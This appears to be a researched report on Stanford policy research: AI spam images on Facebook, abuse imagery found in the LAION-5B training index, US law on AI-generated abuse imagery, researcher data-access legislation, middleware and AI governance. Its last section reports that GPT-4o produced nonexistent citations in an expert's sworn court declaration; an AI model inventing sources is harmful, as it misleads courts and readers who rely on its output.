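AI images reached far more people on Facebook. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 pages that had each posted at least 50 such images. The pages had a median of 81,000 followers and an average of 146,681. One picture of a kitchen drew 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023, making it one of Facebook's most viewed posts. An image of Jesus as a crab, worshiped by other crabs and captioned "Made it with my own hands!", received 209,000 reactions.

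The researchers sorted the pages by what their owners seemed to want. Spam pages sent visitors to websites full of advertising. Scam pages offered products that did not exist, collected personal details or ran on stolen accounts. The owners of the remaining pages were building an audience for no clear purpose. Fifty pages had changed their names, some after a takeover. A touring band's page with about 9,400 followers became "Life Nature" in December 2023 and gained more than 300,000 followers within about a week.

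Much of the images' audience came from Facebook's recommendations. Posts from sources that users did not follow grew from 8 percent of views in the main feed in 2021 to 24 percent in 2023. DiResta and Goldstein suspected that the ranking system promoted the images because people reacted to them. Many commenters did not realize that the images were AI-generated, and some congratulated a child in one of them on a painting.

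DiResta and Goldstein warned that their pages were not a representative sample and that they had inferred motives without interviewing any owners. They found the pages through repeated captions, links between pages and their own feeds, a method more likely to find careless operators. Even so, the study is good evidence that AI images could reach a huge audience without any political purpose. Meta replied that it had acted against the inauthentic pages and demoted the clickbait sites. It had already announced labels for AI images it could detect, but in a follow-up that October, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) found no such label on any image in its sample.

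### Child abuse imagery

The Observatory's work on child safety led to the most concrete changes. In June 2023 Thiel, DiResta and Stamos published *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM* (child sexual abuse material), which described networks of Instagram accounts apparently run by minors advertising sexual images of themselves for sale. Instagram's recommendations had helped buyers find the accounts, and Meta set up a task force in response. A month later, Thiel and DiResta's *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* examined Mastodon, a network of independently run servers with no central safety team. They found 112 matches with known CSAM among about 325,000 posts in two days.

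Both reports concerned photographs and videos of real children. *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), produced with the nonprofit Thorn, examined images made by AI. It found that freely available image models had become good enough to produce realistic abuse imagery. Such imagery was then a small but growing part of the problem.

David Thiel, the Observatory's chief technologist, next studied the data such models had learned from. He examined LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion links to online images with their captions. The German nonprofit LAION had compiled it automatically from the web, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion had trained on parts of it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) relied mainly on hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Child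 protection organizations keep lists of hashes of known illegal images, so a researcher can check a file against the lists without opening it. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match resized copies.

Thiel's team did not view any abuse images. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the US reporting hotline, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where it could. The audit found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported.

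The number of abuse images in LAION-5B is uncertain. Thiel checked only part of the index, and SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) inferred from this that thousands more probably remained. LAION disputed such extrapolations after comparing its index with more than 16 million hashes from child protection groups and further hashes from Thiel. LAION (2024) counted 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008, and called this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. However, hash lists can identify only images that have already been catalogued, so the total could be higher.

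The count also does not measure how much the images contributed to what any model can produce. The 1,008 links made up about 0.000017 percent of the index. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* said that models had trained directly on child sexual abuse material. That is a stronger claim than saying the index contained links to such material, because developers used only part of the index. Still, each image records a crime against a child, and no developer should have had any of them in a training set, whatever their effect on the model.

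LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, the day it learned the report's details. It complained that it had first heard of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although the Observatory had known of the problem for weeks or months. The criticism is fair, because security researchers normally warn the owner of a faulty product first, so that the owner can fix it before others learn how to exploit it. However, the Observatory had reported the links to child protection groups, and 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had earlier discussed the possibility that their datasets contained such material.

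In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset, with the known links removed, and published a way for others to clean their own copies without identifying the illegal items. This did not change models that developers had already trained on the old data. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel had urged platforms to stop offering older image models without safeguards. He praised the cleaned dataset but still wanted the affected models withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

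### What US law reaches

Hash lists are of little use against newly generated images, which match nothing on them. Prosecutors also face a legal difficulty. In 1982 the Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* that the First Amendment does not protect child pornography, because the government has a compelling interest in protecting the children used to make it. In 2002 the Court struck down a ban on computer-generated imagery in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* because making such images harmed no real child. Route Fifty (2025) wrote that this decision effectively made the material legal.

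In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024), Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer at the Observatory, analyzed what prosecutors could still do under the Constitution. The First Amendment does not protect a sexual image faked from pictures of a real, identifiable child, such as a classmate. That child is a victim even though the abuse never took place. The First Amendment also does not protect obscene images, whether or not the child exists. Material is obscene only if it is patently offensive under the law, appeals to a sexual interest by community standards and lacks serious value. A realistic image of an invented child is protected speech if it does not meet this test.

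Even obscenity law has a gap, because the Supreme Court held in 1969 that the government cannot punish people merely for having obscene material at home. It later made an exception for images of real children. In 2025 a federal court in Wisconsin applied the 1969 rule to Anderegg's private possession of AI images and found it protected where the images showed no real child, according to My Privacy Blog's *A collision between constitutional rights, child safety, and rapidly advancing AI technology*. The court's reasoning does not extend to producing or distributing such images. The government appealed.

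Legislators have since strengthened the law mainly where the Constitution clearly allows it. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Most states have also passed laws against AI-generated CSAM. Courts will have to reconcile those laws with the 2002 decision where they cover wholly invented children.

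Federal law requires platforms to report CSAM that they find, so they cannot wait for the courts to decide which AI-generated images are protected. Moderators often cannot tell whether the child in a picture exists. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024), Pfefferkorn predicted that companies would report everything, protected or not, and overload a system that already received more than 30 million reports a year. Real victims would suffer if investigators spent their time looking for children who had never existed.

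Pfefferkorn also studied how platforms can fight abuse on encrypted services, where they cannot read users' messages. In a 2022 survey of online services, she found that providers considered user reports more useful than automated scanning against most kinds of abuse, but not against CSAM.

Pfefferkorn's later work dealt with the legal risk of testing whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Developers routinely test models by trying to elicit harmful output, but U.S. federal law has no general exception for anyone who produces CSAM in a safety test. A tester who succeeds may have committed a serious crime, so a cautious company has reason not to test for CSAM. Pfefferkorn has called for a legal safe harbor for responsible testing. In November 2025, the British government proposed a version of this that would let authorized testers check whether a model's safeguards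 work.

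## Proposals for regulating platforms and AI, and what came of them

The Internet Observatory could usually study only what companies released or left open to outsiders. Persily spent years trying to get researchers more access, first through a voluntary agreement with Facebook and later by drafting a law to compel platforms to share data. Of all the proposals by the center's staff, this one has the clearest link between scholarship and legislation.

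### Social Science One

Persily and Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, founded Social Science One in April 2018 to let academics study Facebook data without Facebook controlling their findings. A company that opens its data usually wants to approve what researchers publish, which makes the results hard to trust. King and Persily therefore split the work between two groups. A commission of senior scholars would sign confidentiality agreements, see what data Facebook held and choose what to release, but would give up the right to publish on it. Other researchers would apply for the data and publish without Facebook's approval. Foundations paid for the research.

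The launch came weeks after the news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. Facebook wanted to look open, but the scandal had also shown it the risk of sharing data with academics. King and Persily wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected the work to take about two months and that it took twenty. They spent most of that time negotiating over privacy. Facebook sometimes argued that European privacy law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred researchers from analyzing data about individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that Facebook, which had paid a $5 billion fine after the scandal, would bear the consequences if they were wrong.

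The main dataset came out in February 2020. It held more than 10 trillion numbers describing 38 million web addresses, each shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times. Researchers could see, for example, how many people of a given age and country had viewed or clicked on a link.

Facebook protected its users with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to published figures. The noise must be large enough that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by no more than a small, fixed factor, so nobody can tell from the figures whether a particular person clicked on a link. The noise distorts small counts most. If it typically shifts a count by 40, a link with 100,000 clicks is almost unaffected, but a link with 30 clicks in one age group may appear to have 70, or fewer than zero. King and Persily compared the effect to having a large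 sample instead of the full data, and King helped develop statistical methods to correct for the noise. They admitted that the noise would make some valid questions about small groups impossible to answer.

The rule of 100 public shares biased the dataset by leaving out the many links that few people had shared. Jennifer Allen and her coauthors compared the dataset with a smaller, representative one and found that it could overstate the share of fake news by as much as four times. Weeks after they published this, Facebook disclosed that it had also accidentally left out US users with no detectable political leaning, as Allen and colleagues (2021) explained in an addendum to their study. These users made up about half of Facebook's American users, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), and researchers had been using the data for two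 years. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, found the error by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook had published about its most viewed content.

No statistical correction could restore people who were missing from the data, and outsiders could not check how Facebook had assembled it. Persily had already concluded that researchers could not rely on companies to share data voluntarily. When he and King announced the dataset, they urged the European Commission and the FTC to protect companies that shared data for research and even to require sharing. The same year, Persily and Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University, published *Social Media and Democracy*, an edited survey of research on disinformation, hate speech, political advertising and related subjects. They argued there that scholars could not settle many of the important questions without data that only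 the companies had.

### A bill to compel access

In October 2021 Persily published a draft law in the first issue of the center's Journal of Online Trust and Safety. Two months later Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, and two colleagues released their own draft, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. In May 2022 Persily and Keller testified at a hearing Coons held on platform transparency. According to Perrino (2023), in *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*, the bill was formally introduced in 2022.

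The *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023) would cover platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States. Researchers at American universities and nonprofits could apply for platform data unless they were affiliated with a law enforcement or intelligence agency. The National Science Foundation would judge each proposal's scientific merit and decide what data it needed. The FTC would set the privacy and security rules, such as requiring encryption or a secure room for the analysis.

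A platform would have to supply data that were necessary for the project, proportionate to it, unavailable elsewhere and feasible to provide without undue burden. Researchers could never obtain private messages, biometric data or precise locations. A platform could appeal to the two agencies on the grounds that it could not provide the data or that sharing them would endanger security or privacy. If it simply refused, the FTC could treat the refusal as an unfair or deceptive practice, which can bring penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The researcher could also ask a court to order the platform to comply. A platform that followed the rules could not be sued merely for handing over the data.

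The bill's weakness is the power it would give to the two agencies. Courts could not review their decisions on which projects qualify, and the FTC would read every analysis before publication to check for personal information and trade secrets. Its drafters chose the National Science Foundation because scientists trusted its peer review. But in 2025 the foundation canceled many grants for research on misinformation, and an administration that dislikes a subject could also not approve applications to study it. The bill would forbid government bodies from seeking the data from researchers, an important protection after the congressional subpoenas to Stanford.

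Coons and the Republican Bill Cassidy reintroduced the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025) in December 2025. They are its only sponsors, down from six in 2023. Platforms would also have to publish a library of ads, figures on content moderation, real-time data on viral posts and descriptions of their ranking systems, according to *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026), from Coons's office. Researchers who automatically collect public posts would gain legal protection if they followed privacy rules. The bill-tracking service Modern Action lists the referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as the latest action. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

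### The European version

The European Union already has such a law. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, gives researchers access to public data on the largest platforms and, through a stricter procedure, to data that the companies keep internal. The internal-data procedure resembles the American bill:

| | US bill (2023 text) | Article 40, internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 50 million monthly US users | 45 million monthly EU users |
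| Applicants | US universities and nonprofits | Research organizations in any country |
| Who approves | Science foundation and FTC | Regulator in the platform's EU home country, usually Ireland |
| Subject | Activity on a platform, in the public interest | Systemic risks in the EU and the platforms' responses |
| Penalty for refusing | FTC penalties or a court order | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
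| Status | In committee | In operation since October 2025 |

A researcher may apply through the regulator in their own country or directly to the regulator in the country where the platform is based. If the regulator in the platform's country approves, it sends the platform a formal request on the researcher's behalf, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, which handles most of the large American platforms.

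Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In a September conference talk, the German social scientist Katrin Weller said that regulators had still approved none, Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. One team applied on the day the portal opened and waited almost four months. Its members wrote in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) that they had failed on five of seven points, including proof of their status as researchers and of their data security.

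Part of the difficulty is that researchers must request specific data without knowing what a company holds. *The Great Data Standoff*, by Bertaglia, Annabell and colleagues, describes a standoff in which platforms expect precise requests about systems that only they know. The law requires platforms to publish data catalogues to help researchers, but Weller called the existing ones superficial.

The rule on public data has had more effect. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, and it has preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach of the same duty. Researchers have also sued. A German court ruled that X should have given the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International data on Germany's election, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. When X then refused to provide data on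 Hungary's election, the group had to go to court again.

Legal requirements to share data with researchers have become more important because companies have withdrawn access they once offered. Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following popular posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The European rules may also soon help people who study AI. In August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, which brings OpenAI under the same research provisions.

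Persily clearly influenced the American bill, which followed his published draft and his testimony. The European Commission proposed researcher access in December 2020, ten months after he and King had called for a mandate, but his influence there is harder to establish because many European researchers wanted the same thing.

### Middleware

Fukuyama led a working group at the center that was concerned more with platforms' power over political debate than with the information they held. The group's 2020 report covered Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple, but its central proposal concerned the companies that rank and moderate political speech. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, Fukuyama said that big private corporations "have neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information people should see. A company that used this power well might later have an owner who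 did not. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 made that concern much more concrete, whatever one thinks of his decisions.

The group proposed middleware, software from independent companies that would rank or filter a platform's content in place of the platform's own system. A Facebook user might choose from a list of approved providers, including ones run by a newspaper, a university or a church. The chosen provider would receive posts from Facebook, then label, hide or reorder them according to its published rules. The group considered versions ranging from labels alone to full control of the ranking.

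In an interview with ProMarket (2020), Fukuyama explained why he preferred middleware to breaking up the companies. People join the social network their friends use, so if Facebook were broken up, one of the pieces might well become dominant again. Middleware would divide control over what people see without splitting the network.

Keller liked the idea but raised practical objections in 2021. The most serious was about privacy. If Ana chooses a provider to filter her feed, the provider needs to see posts that her friend Ben shared only with friends, though Ben never agreed to that. Cambridge Analytica had obtained much of its data in a similar way, through an app that collected information about its users' friends. A provider could work only with public posts, but it would then miss much of what people see on Facebook.

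She also doubted that small providers could afford the work. Facebook pays thousands of moderators in dozens of languages, and each competing provider would have to repeat some of that effort. Providers could share basic services, such as translation or spam detection, but the more they shared, the less users' options would differ. It was also unclear who would pay. The working group suggested that platforms share their advertising revenue, but platforms would resist this, and a provider that depended on the revenue would have the same incentive as the platform to keep people scrolling. Subscriptions would avoid that incentive, but few people are likely to pay for a filter.

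Other critics said that middleware would not stop toxic content and might help people seal themselves off from opposing views. Fukuyama (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, answered that the proposal was meant to reduce the platforms' power over political speech. This is a fair reply about the proposal's purpose, but middleware would still do little for someone who receives threats organized through a feed that another person chose.

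In April 2024 the center and the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, brought experts together to work on these problems. Fukuyama, Keller and DiResta were among the coauthors of the foundation's resulting report, *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*. By then Bluesky, a small rival to X, let users choose feeds and labeling services made by outsiders. Its posts are public, so it avoids the problem of Ben's private post. Bluesky shows that the idea can work technically, but it isn't evidence of the working group's influence, since Twitter announced the project in 2019, a year before the group's report. No legislature has forced a large platform to open its feed to middleware.

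### Keller on lawful speech

Keller's main argument was that laws making platforms responsible for what users say lead them to remove lawful posts along with unlawful ones. If a company can be sued for leaving up a defamatory post but faces no penalty for deleting an accurate one, the safe choice is to delete any post that draws a complaint. Such laws can therefore suppress speech that the government could not constitutionally ban. Keller applied the same reasoning to laws against algorithmic amplification, because a rule that makes platforms hide lawful posts also restricts speech.

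She was equally critical of laws that force platforms to carry speech. Texas and Florida passed such laws in 2021 in response to complaints that platforms censored conservatives. A platform that had to treat all viewpoints alike could either accept racist posts alongside replies to them or ban discussion of race altogether. Keller thought both results would be worse for most users.

The Supreme Court returned the cases on both laws to the lower courts in July 2024, but the majority reasoned that a platform's choices in compiling a feed are protected expression. Fukuyama had argued in a brief that giving users control would restrict speech less than the state laws did. The majority agreed with Keller on an important point, though dozens of others had made similar arguments. Under her position, victims of online abuse may have no one to sue if the poster is anonymous and the platform is protected.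 Keller proposed to address this by improving procedure, with clear notices, appeals for users whose posts a platform removes, and courts to decide hard cases.

### AI governance

Much of the center's work on AI came from people with main posts elsewhere at Stanford. Persily held his chair at the law school. Grotto and Herbert Lin, a physicist who studies cyber conflict, worked mainly at the Center for International Security and Cooperation, also part of FSI. Schaake was also a policy fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the university's main institute for AI research and policy. Reich was associate director there, and HAI also promoted the middleware proposal. These shared appointments make it hard to credit any one unit with these people's influence. Keller and Donahoe were based at the center.

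Persily expected generative AI to help everyone in politics, honest or dishonest, do more of what they already did. In a 2024 essay he warned that exaggerated fears about deepfakes could themselves damage democracy, because people who expect fakes everywhere may stop believing authentic evidence. His latest volume with Tucker, *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science*, covers much more, including labor markets, national security and public administration. More than 50 scholars contributed, and the editors released the draft in May 2026 because the subject was changing so fast, according to Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026).

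Donahoe argued that governments could apply international human rights law to AI instead of inventing a new ethics, because it already covered privacy, discrimination, free expression and fair trials. Most states have accepted these obligations, whereas a company can change its ethical principles at will. However, human rights treaties bind states more than companies and are often too general to guide engineers' design decisions. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, which is based on human rights. No evidence connects the treaty specifically to Donahoe, but she gained a more direct way to influence policy in 2023, when the State Department made her its special envoy for digital freedom.

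In *The Tech Coup* (2024), Schaake argued that technology companies had taken over public functions without public accountability. Her examples include spyware firms that sell surveillance once available only to states, and Starlink, the satellite network that Ukraine's army came to depend on. She wanted limits on the most dangerous products, stricter conditions on public contracts and independent technical experts for legislators. One objection to the word "coup" is that governments often invited the companies in, because the governments lacked the skills or wanted to spy on people themselves. Defenders of the industry add that Europe has regulated technology heavily and produced few large technology companies.

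Schaake also had the most direct role in writing AI rules. She served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, whose 2024 report recommended an international scientific panel. The General Assembly set one up the next year. She then chaired the group that drafted provisions on companies' internal risk management for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

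DigiChina, edited by Graham Webster, translated Chinese technology rules into English and published analysis of them. It translated the April 2023 draft rules on generative AI, which would have required providers to guarantee accurate output, something no developer could do. The final version, issued that July, required only effective measures to improve accuracy. Readers of the draft could see that Chinese regulators had given way on this point, which complicated the common view that the government cared only about control.

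Grotto's program studied technology as a matter of national security. In 2021 he and James Dempsey, a lawyer, examined how companies should handle reports of security flaws in AI systems. A programmer can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, but a flaw in a machine-learning model may come from its training data, and fixing it may require retraining the model. Grotto and Dempsey recommended extending existing disclosure practices to AI instead of building a separate system.

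Lin's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) explained how hacking could start a nuclear crisis by accident. Some American satellites and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If an adversary broke into one to spy on conventional operations, Washington could mistake the intrusion for preparation for a nuclear attack. Lin recommended separating conventional and nuclear systems where possible and keeping the nuclear ones simple. He later applied the same caution to AI, arguing that its risks depend on the task. A program that schedules maintenance is far less dangerous than one that advises on a launch. In 2016, before the center existed, Lin had advised the White House as part of a cybersecurity commission.

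### Hancock as evaluator and expert witness

Hancock's Social Media Lab had a different role in policy, measuring the effects of a law after it passed. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The lab is helping the country's regulator find out whether the policy benefits children. This is difficult because the law covers the whole country at once, so there is no comparable group of Australian children outside it. Researchers have to compare the same children over time, but their habits would have changed with age anyway. Although the lab cannot claim credit for the law, its findings could affect whether other countries copy it.

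Hancock's work as an expert witness damaged Minnesota's defense of its law against election deepfakes. In November 2024, while co-director of the center, he submitted a declaration supporting the law, which a YouTube creator and a state legislator had challenged on First Amendment grounds. He wrote, under penalty of perjury, that deepfakes were persuasive and hard to counter. The plaintiffs' lawyers discovered that two of the articles he cited did not exist and that another citation named the wrong authors.

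Hancock said he had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration. He had left notes to himself to add citations, which had apparently prompted the model to generate some. He apologized and stood by his conclusions, and the state asked to file a corrected version. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused the request and excluded the declaration. She accepted that he had not meant to deceive anyone, but wrote that his use of false citations "shatters his credibility with this Court." She declined to suspend the law the same day, on other grounds.
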